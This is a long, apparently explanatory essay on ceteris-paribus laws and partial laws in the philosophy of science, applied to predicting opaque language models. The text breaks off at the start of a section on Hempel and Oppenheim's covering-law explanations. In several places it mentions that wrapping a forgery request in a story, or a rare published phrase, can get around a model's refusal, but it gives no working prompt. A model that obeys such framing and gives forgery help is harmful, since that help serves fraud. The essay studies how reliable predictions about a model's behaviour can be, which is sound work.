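# Predicting learned systems from partial laws and ceteris-paribus explanations

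## What are partial laws and ceteris-paribus explanations?

*Ceteris paribus* is Latin for "other things being equal". A ceteris-paribus law is a generalisation that people take to hold when other things are equal, or when nothing interferes, and a ceteris-paribus explanation accounts for an outcome using such a law. The phrase has its longest history in economics, where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces it to Petrus Olivi in 1295 and names William Petty, in 1662, as probably the first to use it in an English publication. Petty argued that if new mines gave a man two ounces of silver for the effort that used to yield one, corn at ten shillings the bushel would be as cheap as it had been at five, *caeteris paribus*. Philosophers of science took up the phrase in earnest in the 1980s. The idea matters for artificial intelligence because much of what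 people know about how an AI system behaves carries this qualification.

A law, in the traditional philosophical sense, is a true and universal statement about nature that also supports claims about what would have happened in cases that never arose. Newton's second law is a standard example. An explanation is an account of why something happened, and a prediction is a claim about an outcome that nobody has yet observed. In training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a program, usually a neural network, until the program's outputs fit a body of data. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that someone wrote. The recurring example below is a language model, which learns from a large amount of text and produces text. A learned system is opaque if people can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand its inner workings well enough to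 derive its behaviour from them.

Outside fundamental physics, most useful generalisations have exceptions. A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, but not in every case. The number of species on an island, S, grows with the island's area, A, as S = cA^z, where c and z are constants for a given group of species and of islands, but some islands do not fit. Scientists still use these generalisations to explain and predict. How they can do so depends partly on what "other things being equal" means, and the phrase has more than one meaning.

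### Equal, or absent

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz separated two of those meanings. Schurz (2002), in *Ceteris paribus laws*, called one comparative and the other exclusive.

A comparative ceteris-paribus clause takes "other things equal" literally. It compares two states of a system that differ in a variable X. Under a law with this clause, an increase in X increases (or decreases) a second variable, Y, provided that every X-independent variable keeps its value. A variable is X-independent if X does not cause it, though it may cause X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that, other things equal, more alcohol in a driver's blood raises the probability of an accident. The road, the weather and the car have to stay the same, but the driver's reaction time can change because alcohol affects it. Holding reaction time fixed would remove part of alcohol's effect on the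 probability of an accident.

The corresponding claim about language models is "other things equal, a larger model makes fewer errors". Here X is the number of adjustable values in the network and Y is the error rate on some test. The claim sounds complete, but it leaves a choice open. The computation that training takes grows with the size of the model and also with the amount of data. If engineers choose the amount of data without regard to size, the data stay the same and the computation rises. If they work to a fixed computing budget, a larger model gets less data, and the amount of data has become a consequence of size. "Other things equal" therefore covers at least two different comparisons, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the other. (Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate error to size, data and computation, keep these quantities apart.)

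A law with an exclusive clause connects a condition A with an outcome B on the assumption that disturbing factors are absent, not just constant. For example, the law that planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, requires that no significant force except the sun's act on the planet. A large, steady pull from another body would satisfy a comparative clause but still keep the orbit from being an ellipse. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright suggested that "other things being right" would be a better translation of "ceteris paribus" for this use. An example for a learned model is "unless something interferes, this model refuses requests for help with forging a passport". If someone puts every request inside the same story that gets around the refusal, the interference is constant, but the model complies each time.

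Schurz's second distinction applies only to exclusive clauses, which are definite if they list the disturbing factors and indefinite if they do not. "This kettle will boil within five minutes if it has power and the lid is on" is definite because it lists two conditions that anyone can check. Another definite claim is "this model refuses requests for help with forging a passport, provided that the request is in English, it is the first message of the conversation and nobody has retrained the model since the test". Either claim may be wrong, but it is clear what would show it to be false.

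"Birds can fly, other things being equal" is indefinite. A bird may be a penguin, or have a broken wing or oil on its feathers, and however long the list of exceptions grows, some other bird will be unable to fly for a reason not on it. The claim that the model refuses "unless something interferes", without specifying what counts as interference, is also indefinite. Schurz judged such laws almost vacuous, an objection the next section discusses.

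Many laws carry both kinds of clause. The law that a rise in demand raises the price requires supply to stay the same, which is a comparative condition, and price controls to be absent, which is an exclusive one. Comparative laws rarely hold for all values of the other variables. One that does is the force law of classical physics, in which increasing one component force adds to the acceleration whatever the mass and the other forces are. Schurz proved that such an unrestricted law holds only where the causes do not interact, in a technical sense he defined. In moderately complex systems they usually do interact, and the comparative law then holds only within some range of the other variables. There is no obvious reason to expect language models to be an exception, and making a model larger, for example, may do little if it has too little data.

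An experimenter can test a comparative law without knowing what the other variables are. She splits a sample at random, raises X in one half and compares Y across the two. Random assignment gives both halves the same mixture of everything else, apart from chance differences. But the result strongly confirms the law only for the population from which she drew the sample. The change in X may also have changed something else that affected Y. For example, a new teaching method may do better in a trial because its novelty raised the teachers' morale. Random assignment does not help in the same way with a "nothing interferes" clause. In a later paper, *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws* (2014), Schurz put the contrast in terms of logic. A literal "all others being equal" law covers all values of the remaining variables, while an "all others being right" generalisation requires only that the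 connection holds at some values. The second is much less useful for prediction, because knowing that the model refuses in some circumstances is not by itself a reason to think that tomorrow's circumstances will be among them.

### Mill and Marshall on studying one cause at a time

A partial law is a generalisation that covers only some of the factors that determine an outcome, or that holds only over some range of conditions. John Stuart Mill described the regularity of nature as "a tissue of partial regularities, called laws" in a heading of his *System of Logic*, and he defended the deliberate use of such laws in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844).

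Mill's example was economics, which treats people as if they wanted only wealth, except that they also dislike labour and want present comforts. He remarked that no economist was ever so absurd as to believe that people are really like this, and the assumption is only a method. When several causes produce an effect together, the law of the effect combines the laws of its causes, so the investigator has to learn each of those laws separately. Astronomers had to know the laws of the centripetal and tangential forces before they could explain the motion of the planets. Economists work out what the desire for wealth would produce if nothing else acted, then add or subtract the effects of the other causes at work in the particular case. Mill called these the disturbing causes and insisted that they have laws of their own. Friction is an example, since engineers once guessed how much to deduct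 for it and later could calculate the amount.

Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that laws of causation should be stated as tendencies. A rising balloon still obeys the law of gravitation. It tends to fall like everything else, but the air pushes it up more strongly than gravity pulls it down. On this view, a partial law can be strictly true even when the outcome it points to doesn't occur.

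The method assumes, as Mill made clear, that causes acting together each go on producing their separate effects. Forces in mechanics do this, so their total effect is a sum. The assumption fails in chemical combination. Nobody could have deduced from studying hydrogen and oxygen separately, however thoroughly, that together they would produce water; that took an experiment on the two combined. Mill thought the mechanical pattern was by far the more common. Whether the influences on a learned system's behaviour add up has to be found out for each system, because partial laws about single factors predict the whole only if the influences add up or someone also knows how they combine.

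The best-known image of this procedure comes from the economist Alfred Marshall. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), he wrote that an investigator facing a complex question breaks it up and puts the inconvenient causes for a time into "a pound called Caeteris Paribus", a pound being an enclosure for stray cattle. The investigator still accepts that these causes exist and brings them back later, a few at a time. Marshall added that a narrower question can be handled more exactly but corresponds less closely to real life.

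In his example of the fish market, whether higher demand raises or lowers the normal price depends on what goes into the pound. If a cattle disease makes meat scarce for a year or two, demand for fish rises. Marshall sets aside the weather, whose effects cancel out too quickly to matter, and the number of people who grow up as fishermen, which changes too slowly. The normal price then rises because of the cost of drawing old boats and reluctant sailors back into fishing. If the higher demand lasts for a generation, new fishermen grow up, boatbuilding and net-making become better organised, and the normal price falls, provided the sea shows no sign of running out of fish. Both statements are correct because their ceteris-paribus clauses differ.

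Marshall's statement of the general principle combined two conditions that Schurz later separated. He wrote that economics studies the effects of causes on condition that other things are equal and that the causes can work undisturbed. He added that authors seldom repeat these conditions and leave readers to supply them from common sense, which fails when people quote a doctrine secondhand. "Larger models make fewer errors" is the kind of claim that people repeat without its conditions.

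### Interventions and distribution shift

An intervention is a change that someone makes to one factor from outside, so that the factor no longer depends on its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ceteris Paribus Laws* give the philosopher James Woodward's stricter definition. An intervention on X with respect to Y must cause X and be the only thing that X then depends on. It can affect Y only through X, and it must be statistically independent of Y's other causes.

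Drivers who have been drinking are probably also on the road at night more often, so comparing accident records mixes the effects of alcohol and darkness. Giving drinks to randomly chosen volunteers in a driving simulator separates the two. Likewise, two commercial language models of different sizes also differ in training data, methods and year, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. Training two models on the same data by the same method, with only the size changed, comes close to an intervention on size. It also satisfies a comparative clause, because the variables that do not depend on size stay the same.

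Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which people use it. The "distribution" is how often each kind of case occurs. For example, a company may test a model on short questions in English and then sell it to people who hold hour-long conversations in Portuguese. Marshall gave an everyday example. Bricklayers in most of England would normally work for tenpence an hour, while in Johannesburg it might be normal to refuse much less than a pound a day. A forecast of Johannesburg wages based on English observations would have failed, even though those observations were accurate. Unlike an intervention, which changes one known factor on purpose, a shift may change many factors at once, sometimes without anyone noticing.

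### The form of a conditional prediction

Every prediction from a partial law has four parts: a generalisation, a stated condition, a clause about everything else, and a conclusion. The first column of examples below adapts a case that the philosophers Canfield and Lehrer published in 1961.

| Part | A thread | A larger model | A refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | A thread breaks under a weight beyond its tensile strength | A larger model makes fewer errors | This model refuses requests for help with forging a passport |
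| Condition | This thread carries such a weight | The new model is twice the size of the old one | The next user will make such a request |
| Clause about everything else | Nothing else acts on the thread or the weight | Both models learn from the same data by the same method and face the same test | Nothing interferes |
| Conclusion | The thread will break | The new model will make fewer errors than the old one | The model will refuse |

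Canfield and Lehrer argued that the conclusion does not follow from the first two parts. If a magnet above the weight holds it up, the thread survives even though the weight is attached to it. One can add "and there is no magnet" to the law, but something else might hold the weight up. The law would have to rule out every such thing, and they argued that the attempt to list them all would never end.

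A little arithmetic shows how far the conclusion depends on the third part. Write A for the condition, C for the clause and B for the conclusion. Then

P(B | A) = P(B | A and C) × P(C | A) + P(B | A and not C) × P(not C | A).

Suppose the law never fails when its clause is satisfied, so that P(B | A and C) is 1. If the clause has a 0.7 chance of being satisfied, the law guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.7. The true probability may be higher, since the thread may break or the model may refuse even when something has interfered, but the law doesn't cover those cases.

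A physicist can estimate P(C | A) reasonably well for the thread. She knows that only forces matter, so she can look for magnets and supports and ignore the thread's colour. We have no such guide for an opaque system. Whether a language model refuses a request might depend on the request's wording or language, the earlier conversation, instructions from the company that runs the service, or a detail that no human reader would think relevant. Without an account of the inner workings, nobody can tell in advance which of these the clause has to cover, so it stays indefinite. Schrenk (2004), in *Real ceteris paribus Laws*, separates this difficulty from the question of whether laws themselves have exceptions: a prediction can go wrong simply because the people who made it did not know all the relevant factors.

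We can estimate how often a model will refuse requests without listing the factors that might disturb its behavior. If it refused 990 of 1,000 test requests, the estimated refusal rate is 99%. Applying that estimate to the next request still requires a ceteris-paribus assumption, namely that the request comes from the same mixture of cases as the test (no distribution shift). Because the system is opaque, we can't see which differences between test and use would change that rate.

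Mill also attributed the uncertainty of economics to the difficulty of knowing which causes are at work in a given case. If an infallible authority revealed them, he wrote in the *Essays*, and the science were perfect, "we should become prophets". But people have to find the causes by observation, and close attention to one draws attention away from the rest. He therefore recommended comparing predictions with outcomes wherever possible, since a mismatch is often the only sign of a disturbing cause that everyone had overlooked.

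## How can a law that allows exceptions support a prediction?

Mill's advice to compare predictions with outcomes works only if a mismatch can count against the law. A law that holds "unless something interferes" makes this difficult, because anyone who wants to keep the law can blame each mismatch on an interference. Lange (1993) presented this problem as a dilemma in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*.

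One economic law is that the price of a good rises when demand rises and supply stays constant. As a strict law, without exceptions, it is almost certainly false. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) lists exceptions such as mass irrationality, sellers who do not know that demand has risen, and natural disasters. Excluding these by name does not make the law strictly true, since there are always others. Adding "so long as nothing interferes" covers them all, but the law may then mean only that the price rises unless it doesn't. No observation could conflict with that, and nobody could use it to forecast a price.

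Likewise, the claim that a model refuses requests for help with forging a passport is false if the model helps even one user do it. Adding "unless something interferes" makes the claim compatible with any record of the model's responses, including one in which it complies nine times out of ten.

Lange credited the dilemma to Carl Hempel, although Earman and Roberts argue that Hempel's *Provisoes* (1988) concerned a different problem, how to apply a theory to a particular case. Lange illustrated the dilemma with a metal bar, which expands in proportion to its rise in temperature unless someone is hammering on its ends, it sits in a rigid casing, and so on. Earman, Roberts and Smith replied in *Ceteris Paribus Lost* (2002) that this list of exceptions is endless only in everyday language. In the language of physics, it is enough to require that no external stresses act on the bar's boundary.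 In mechanics, every interference of this kind has to act through stress, so a physicist can exclude even those she has never thought of. People who work with an opaque system can't do this, because they don't know what its disturbances act through.

Philosophers have given several answers to the dilemma, mostly to explain how hedged laws can be true. A forecaster needs a more specific answer that justifies making a prediction while the interfering factors are still unknown.

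### Completing the law

The ceteris paribus clause may stand for conditions that somebody could in principle write down. Jerry Fodor held a view like this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes along with replies to it. He observed that psychologists usually cannot explain the exceptions to their laws in psychological terms, but a lower-level science may be able to. For example, a person who wants a drink and believes there is water in the kitchen will normally go there. If she has a stroke on the way, neurology explains why she didn't arrive.

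Fodor called the missing condition a completer. Let A be the condition in the law, B the outcome, and R the physical state that amounts to A in a particular case (a "realizer" of A). Then C is a completer if R and C together guarantee B but neither does alone. In the simplest version of the account, the law is true if every realizer of A has a completer.

Stephen Schiffer objected that a mental state such as wanting a drink can have very different physical realizers, and probably not all of them have completers. Fodor accepted this and allowed a realizer to lack a completer for one law as long as it had completers for many other laws about the same state. Mott pointed out that this revised rule wrongly counts "other things equal, a thirsty person eats salt" as a true law. Probably no realizer of thirst has a completer that leads to eating salt, but there are completers for plenty of other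 laws about thirst. A later repair requires that enough of the realizers have completers for the law in question.

None of these versions helps a forecaster who does not know what C is. Even if the forecaster knows that some condition would guarantee the outcome, they cannot tell whether it will be satisfied tomorrow. Language models are a good example, because anyone who has a model's files has the lower-level description. The numbers in the network, the exact text of the conversation and any random numbers that the program uses to choose words together determine the reply. A completer therefore exists for practically every refusal, but the easiest one to find is the rest of that particular conversation, which covers a single case.

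Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey dropped the requirement to state the completer in advance. They compared a ceteris-paribus clause to a cheque, because whoever asserts the law promises to explain every exception by some factor for which there is independent evidence. If a model helps with a forgery, a defender of the refusal law can't just say that something must have interfered. They have to identify a factor, such as the story the user put around the request, and show from other evidence that such stories change what the model does.

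Pietroski and Rey's requirement excludes the crudest excuses, but critics found that it also allows absurd laws. Earman and colleagues give the example "other things equal, white substances are safe for human consumption". Some white substances are poisonous, but in each case chemistry explains why, and the explanation has plenty of independent support. Schurz proved, more generally, that the requirement demands little more than that each outcome, whether B or not B, has a deterministic cause that someone could identify independently. He therefore called such laws almost vacuous. If outcomes do have such causes, a law can qualify even when A has nothing to do with B, as in "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo". Where outcomes are partly random, the requirement excludes respectable laws.

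The opposite of the refusal law, "Other things equal, this model complies with requests for help with forging a passport", also passes the test if the model has sometimes complied. Its developers' training explains all the refusals, and there is independent evidence of that training. Since both laws pass but lead to opposite predictions, a forecaster can't use the test to choose between them for the next request. Explanations of what happens inside a network can fail in a similar way, by fitting whatever the network does. It is still worth insisting on an independent explanation after a prediction fails, because the search may turn up a disturbing factor to look out for, though this helps only with later predictions.

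### Replacing the law with testable claims

Earman and colleagues concluded that there are no ceteris-paribus laws. Schiffer likewise argued that neither biology nor any higher-level science has genuine laws of its own.

The critics' main argument is about testing. Suppose the law is that, other things equal, all Fs are Gs, and we learn that x is an F. It does not follow that x is a G, and we can't even give a probability that it is, because the law contains no information about how often other things fail to be equal. (In the earlier formula for P(B | A), P(C | A) is missing.) We could assume that other things are equal in this case. If we can check this assumption, whatever we check can replace the clause, and the result is an ordinary strict law. Otherwise, the prediction depends on something untestable.

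Some philosophers reply that a strong correlation between F and G in a large population confirms the hedged law. Earman and colleagues accept that it confirms a claim about the correlation in that population, and perhaps in some wider class of populations, but they see no reason to infer a further, vaguer claim. Their example is "other things equal, smoking causes cancer". An oncologist asked what she means by this can answer that smokers are more likely than non-smokers to get lung cancer, and that in the laboratory certain compounds from tobacco smoke make normal cells cancerous at a higher rate than usual. Both claims are precise enough to test. The original statement may be shorthand for these claims, or she may use it to express commitment to a research programme that explains cancer partly by smoking. She could also withdraw the statement and keep all her data, for instance if she came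 to believe that a common cause produced both the smoking and the cancer.

This is sound advice for forecasters, who can base a forecast on a measured refusal rate but not on "it refuses unless something interferes." But people who add such clauses usually want to apply their findings to next month's traffic, or to another country's, and the rate may not hold there if the distribution has shifted. Roberts seems to have felt the need for something more. Reutlinger and Unterhuber (2014) report in *Thinking about Non-Universal Laws* that he later defended a positive account, on which ceteris-paribus statements are vague statistical laws whose content depends partly on the speaker's own situation.

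### Invariance and randomised experiments

James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock dropped the requirement that a law hold everywhere. On their view, a relation can serve as a law if it continues to hold under some range of interventions. A relation Y = f(X) is invariant if, for at least two values of X, Y takes the value f gives when an intervention sets X to that value. The gas law pV = NkT meets this condition if it correctly describes a gas at 30°C and would still do so if someone heated the gas to 40°C. "All golden spheres have a diameter of less than a mile" does not meet it, even if it is true, because turning a larger sphere into gold would not shrink it.

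Beyond this minimum, invariance comes in degrees. An equation that predicts a plant's growth from the amounts of water and fertiliser may hold for moderate amounts but fail if someone floods the pot. Economists expect the principles of rational choice to hold when prices change or when people learn new information. Brain surgery could make a selfish trader generous, but this doesn't trouble economists because it hardly ever happens.

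A forecaster who relies on invariance needs to know the range of X over which interventions have confirmed the relation, but she doesn't need a list of possible interferers. She predicts within that range, for background conditions like those of the tests. The restriction on background conditions matters because Woodward and Hitchcock's minimal test concerns only the variables in the relation, so a relation can pass it and still fail when background conditions change. For this sort of reason, Lange thinks the test is too weak to separate laws from accidents, and it is certainly too weak to support a forecast about new conditions.

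A little algebra shows why random assignment lets an experimenter test a relation without knowing what the background contains. Let X be 1 for the cases that get some treatment and 0 for those that don't. Let Z stand for everything else that affects Y and that X does not influence. Z may include thousands of factors that nobody has named. Write f(x, z) for the average value of Y when X = x and Z = z. If a coin toss decides the value of X, then X carries no information about Z, and each combination of background factors is equally likely in both groups:

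P(z | X = 1) = P(z | X = 0) = P(z).

The expected difference in Y between the groups is then

Σ P(z) × [f(1, z) − f(0, z)],

where the sum runs over all the values of Z. Each bracket compares cases that differ in X and agree in everything that X does not influence, exactly as a comparative clause requires. The experimenter never has to know the individual brackets. Their average appears in her data as the plain difference between the two groups, apart from chance. With 500 cases in each group and a yes-or-no outcome that occurs about half the time, chance typically adds or removes about three percentage points.

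As an invented example, suppose a developer wants to know whether a model refuses more forgery requests if its instructions include the sentence "Check that the request is legal". She adds the sentence for a random half of the requests. Suppose also that, unknown to her, the sentence raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points for requests in English and lowers it by 10 points for requests in Portuguese. If 90% of her requests are in English and the rest in Portuguese, the expected result is

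0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 points.

The experiment correctly detects a rise, even though she never thought about language. But if the company then enters a market where only 20% of requests are in English, the effect there will be

0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4 points.

The sentence now makes refusals less common, even though the experiment was sound. The weights P(z) in the formula describe the population she sampled, and a different population has different weights. The result therefore applies directly only to the population she sampled. Extending it requires either tests in other populations or a reason to think that the bracketed terms are all about the same.

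As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a negative result supports a more general conclusion than a positive one. If the two groups do not differ, that is strong evidence against the unrestricted law that raising X always raises Y, because the average of effects that are all positive cannot be zero. X may still have an effect, since increases in some cases can cancel decreases in others. If a third of the requests had been in English, for example, the developer's sentence would have appeared to do nothing.

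### Reliable enough for a purpose

Lange himself did not think the dilemma was fatal to such laws. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, Lange (2002) denied both that an open-ended clause has to be empty and that a law has to be strictly true.

Lange's main example is the chemical law that a compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass, other things equal. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms replace some of its aluminium atoms at random, and the mass of chromium for a given mass of oxygen can differ by a factor of five between samples. Polyoxyethylene is an exception because its molecules are chains of varying length. A chemist who understands these two cases can see that the mineral olivine is like ruby and that nylon is like polyoxyethylene, without first measuring their proportions. So the clause "other things equal" has content, even if she could not list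 every exception it covers. Lange contrasts this with a man who claims he can run a four-minute mile, other things equal. When he fails on a good track and in good health, he gives as his excuse that the race took place on the third Sunday in March.

Scientists also don't need to know about every disturbing factor. When they discovered Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume is constant at a given temperature, they didn't know that the size of the molecules and the forces between them cause deviations. They knew enough to restrict the law to fairly low pressures, fairly high temperatures and purposes that tolerate some inaccuracy. A factor is negligible, in Lange's sense, if it arises too rarely or makes too little difference to make the law unreliable for those purposes. So a law can be a reliable rule of inference even if it has exceptions that its ceteris-paribus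 clause doesn't cover.

Lange used the idea of stability to separate such laws from regularities that merely happen to hold. A set of claims is stable for the purposes of a science if all of them would remain reliable under every supposition that is relevant to the science and consistent with the set. One of his examples is the law relating the number of species on an island to its area, S = cA^z. Biogeographers want to know how many species Montserrat would have if it were half the size, so the law has to hold under that supposition. (If z were 0.25, the island would keep about 84% of its species, since 0.5^0.25 is about 0.84.) The law would fail if the Earth had lacked a magnetic field and cosmic rays had prevented life from arising, but this does not count against it, because biogeographers are not interested in that case. Lange left open whether island biogeography has any laws, since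 there may be too many important influences on each island for a few general claims to be reliable.

Of all the answers to the dilemma, this one comes closest to how engineers use rules of thumb. It permits predictions from incomplete knowledge and ties them to a stated purpose. But it relies on two things that are weak for an opaque system. The first is similarity to known exceptions. The chemist can judge whether olivine is "something like" ruby because she knows why ruby is an exception. A developer may know that wrapping a request in a story can get around a refusal, but she does not know why it works. She therefore can't tell in advance whether a string of meaningless characters is similar enough to the story, in the relevant way, to get around the refusal too.

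The other weak support for a prediction is that exceptions are rare enough to ignore. Economists can ignore the possibility that a comet will destroy the market, because comets that large rarely strike and people's opinions about comets do not change how often they do. But a phrase that defeats a model's refusals may be extremely rare until someone publishes it.

### Tendencies and the rules for combining them

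Mill avoided exceptions by stating laws as tendencies, so even a rising balloon still tends to fall. Experimenters commonly isolate a factor to find out what it does alone, then use the result in situations where many other factors act. Building on Mill's idea, Nancy Cartwright argued that this practice makes sense only if the factor has a fixed capacity that it keeps from one situation to another.

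Andreas Hüttemann developed a version of the dispositional account in which a law is true if systems of the relevant kind have the disposition the law attributes to them, whether or not they ever display it fully. The law then needs no ceteris-paribus clause. This also deals with a difficulty that *All Else Being Equal* (Lipton 1999) raised about laws whose conditions are never satisfied. Planets move in ellipses, other things equal, but no planet moves in an exact ellipse, because the other planets disturb it. If the law is about a disposition, it can still be true of the planets.

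Knowing that a system has a tendency is not enough to predict what it will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an objection from Earman and Roberts, who asked how a tendency that may or may not be dominant could explain what we observe. In mechanics, this objection has a good reply. If gravity pulls a charged particle down with a force of 3 units and an electric field pushes it up with a force of 5, the particle accelerates as if a single force of 2 units were pushing it up. We can predict this because we know both forces and that forces add as vectors. An unknown third force would still make the prediction wrong.

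Such rules are probably not available everywhere, and language models have none as general as vector addition. Developers may train a model both to answer questions fully and to refuse requests that could cause harm, and find that each tendency is strong when they test it on its own. If a novelist then asks how her character would forge a passport, both tendencies are relevant, and their separate strengths do not determine how likely the model is to refuse.

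Lipton's second difficulty is that the original dilemma returns when we try to describe what triggers a disposition. "The model has a disposition to refuse, which it displays when nothing prevents it" still contains a ceteris-paribus clause, "when nothing prevents it". Earman and colleagues add an argument from Hume about induction. Attributing a hidden power to something does not show that it will have the same power next time, which a prediction requires.

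### Normal cases

Schurz proposed that in biology and the social sciences "other things equal, As are Bs" means that As are normally Bs, which in his view implies that most As are Bs. His account avoids a problem with accounts that only require disturbances to be absent, which can count "other things equal, there are no clouds in the sky" as a correct law even though it would predict the weather poorly in most places. A forecaster can use a law about what is normal to predict that the next A will probably be a B, without knowing what causes the exceptions.

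Schurz also gave a reason to expect high probabilities. Living things have mechanisms that compensate for disturbances and keep them in working order. They would not have survived unless they were in working order most of the time. He extended the argument to the products of cultural evolution, and one of his examples is that turning the ignition key normally starts the car.

Training resembles selection in that it keeps changes to the network that improve its outputs on the training data. By analogy, we might expect a trained model to behave normally on inputs like those it was trained on. The analogy gives no reason to expect this for other inputs, just as the evolution of birds gives no reason to expect them to fly in a vacuum.

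Reasoning about what is normal also differs from ordinary deduction, in which adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion. Someone who learns that a particular bird has a broken wing should stop predicting that it will fly, even though birds still normally fly. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. With numbers we can work out which predictions survive. Suppose a model refuses 97% of forgery requests and 98% of those requests are in English. The requests that are in English and get help make up at most 3% of the total, so the model refuses at least

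1 − 0.03/0.98 ≈ 96.9%

of the English ones. Nothing follows about the remaining 2%. The model could comply with every one of them and still refuse 97% of all requests. A high overall rate therefore supports predictions about common kinds of case, and it may support none about a rare kind.

Wolfgang Spohn explains such laws in terms of belief rather than frequency. He takes "other things equal" to mean "other things normal", where normal conditions are those that usually obtain in the small part of space and time that we inhabit. Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, holds for well-made springs handled with ordinary care. It was useful before physicists had worked out most of the conditions under which it holds. Spohn represents such beliefs by ranking possible worlds by how exceptional they are. Worlds of rank 0 are normal, worlds of rank 1 contain exceptions,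 worlds of rank 2 contain exceptions to those exceptions, and so on. A person believes the law if it is true in every world she ranks 0.

What she may then predict depends on how well she knows what is normal. Shopkeepers had generations of experience with spring balances and their expectations were mostly right, but nobody has comparable experience with a model released last week.

### Unknown mechanisms

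Strevens's proposal comes closest to the situation of someone studying an opaque system. In *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, Strevens (2012) argued that scientists can state a law without knowing its conditions, because the "other things equal" clause refers to a mechanism, which determines those conditions. On his account, "other things equal, Fs are Gs" means roughly that when conditions O hold, being F brings about being G through mechanism M. M is whatever mechanism the scientists intend to study. O includes everything M needs to operate and the absence of anything that would interfere with it or later undo its effect.

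His best example is from astronomy. In 1912 Henrietta Leavitt described a group of stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud whose brightness rose and fell in a distinctive pattern. The brighter ones took longer to complete a cycle. One version of the relation is

absolute magnitude = −2.81 log P − 1.43,

where P is the period in days and a lower magnitude means a brighter star. A star with a ten-day period has a magnitude of −4.24. Leavitt did not know why the stars varied. According to Strevens, her hypothesis was nevertheless about a definite mechanism, whichever one was responsible for the variation in her sample. More than once, astronomers have later found stars that looked similar but did not fit a relation of this sort, and have discovered that a different mechanism made them vary. They then classified these stars as a new type and did not treat them as counterexamples.

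Hedged laws can still be false. Strevens imagines biologists who find a population of grey ravens and learn decades later that a pollutant had blocked the birds' normal colouring. The grey ravens do not refute the law that ravens are black, since their colour did not come from the natural mechanism. But if ravens had turned out to be naturally grey, the law would have been false. Economists also cannot make a failed law true by finding some mechanism that fits it. After the Second World War, many of them believed that higher inflation went with lower unemployment. One mechanism does have that effect, but it requires people's expectations about inflation to stay constant. The economists' claim was about the actual post-war economies, where expectations could easily change, and it was false.

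A tester could make the same kind of claim about a language model, that whatever mechanism made it refuse the test requests will make it refuse others when that mechanism can operate. For such a claim to pick out a mechanism, Strevens requires a well-defined sample, an observer-independent fact about which cases share a mechanism, and a single mechanism behind all or nearly all of the sample. The tests supply the sample, but it is less clear that they involve a single mechanism. A model might refuse some requests because they contain the word "forge" and others because of their subject. Medical researchers would have been in this position if they had made claims about diabetes before learning that it has two types with different causes. Strevens thinks such claims can still be useful. He is harsher about the Victorian diagnosis of hysteria. It covered symptoms with many unrelated causes,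 so a law about "the" mechanism of hysteria would have referred to no mechanism.

Even a successful reference to a mechanism does not give the tester a prediction. Strevens accepts that scientists may not know what their own hypothesis predicts in a given case, because they cannot always tell whether O holds. The biologists in his example learned only decades later that the grey ravens had been irrelevant. Similarly, if researchers learned next year that an unusual prompt had blocked the model's refusal mechanism, that might save the law, but it would not help anyone who had relied on the refusal.

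To make a forecast, the tester also needs to know how often the unstated conditions hold. In Strevens's account, the choice between words such as "all" and "some" reflects this frequency. A sperm is almost certain to fertilise an egg when the conditions are right, but the conditions are right so rarely that we should say only that some sperm do. We learn such frequencies by observation, and like the result of a randomised experiment, they apply first to the population we observed.

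### The accounts compared

| Account | What the forecaster must know | What she may predict | Where the licence ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion by a lower-level science (Fodor) | The completing condition, and that it holds in this case | The outcome, with certainty | At once, if she knows only that a completer exists |
| Independent explanation of exceptions (Pietroski and Rey) | Afterwards, what caused each exception | Nothing in advance | Before the first prediction, since opposite laws can both pass |
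| Replacement by precise claims (Earman and colleagues) | Measured frequencies or other tested facts | Whatever those facts support | At the population or conditions that the facts describe |
| Invariance (Woodward and Hitchcock) | The range of interventions over which the relation has held | The effect of changing X within that range | Outside the range, or when the background changes |
| Randomised test of a comparative law | That assignment was random, and which population the sample came from | The average effect of X in that population | In populations with a different mixture of background factors |
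| Stability for a purpose (Lange) | The main disturbing factors, and why they disturb | Outcomes accurate enough for the purpose | Where the purpose changes, or a neglected factor becomes common |
| Tendencies (Mill, Cartwright, Hüttemann) | All the important tendencies present, and how they combine | Their joint outcome | Where no rule of combination is known, or a tendency is missing from the list |
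| High probability (Schurz) | That most As are Bs | That the next A will probably be a B | In rare kinds of case, and in conditions that selection did not cover |
| Normal conditions (Spohn) | What is normal for the system | That the law will hold in normal circumstances | Where experience is too short to show what is normal |
| Reference to an unknown mechanism (Strevens) | That the new case involves the same mechanism, and how often its conditions hold | The mechanism's usual effect, about that often | Where several mechanisms are at work, or nobody can tell whether the conditions hold |

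## Does an explanation of behaviour also predict it?

After a model helps someone forge a passport, its developers can usually find something in the conversation that explains the failure, even if none of them predicted it. According to the symmetry thesis, such an explanation is incomplete. Hempel and Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had known its premises in time could have used them to predict the event.

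### The covering-law argument

Their first example is a mercury thermometer that somebody plunges into hot water. The mercury falls for a moment and then quickly rises. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room inside, so the column drops. Once the heat reaches the mercury, it expands more than the glass and the column climbs. Hempel and Oppenheim gave such explanations the form of an argument:

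- C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (statements of particular conditions)
- L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
- Therefore E (a description of the event)

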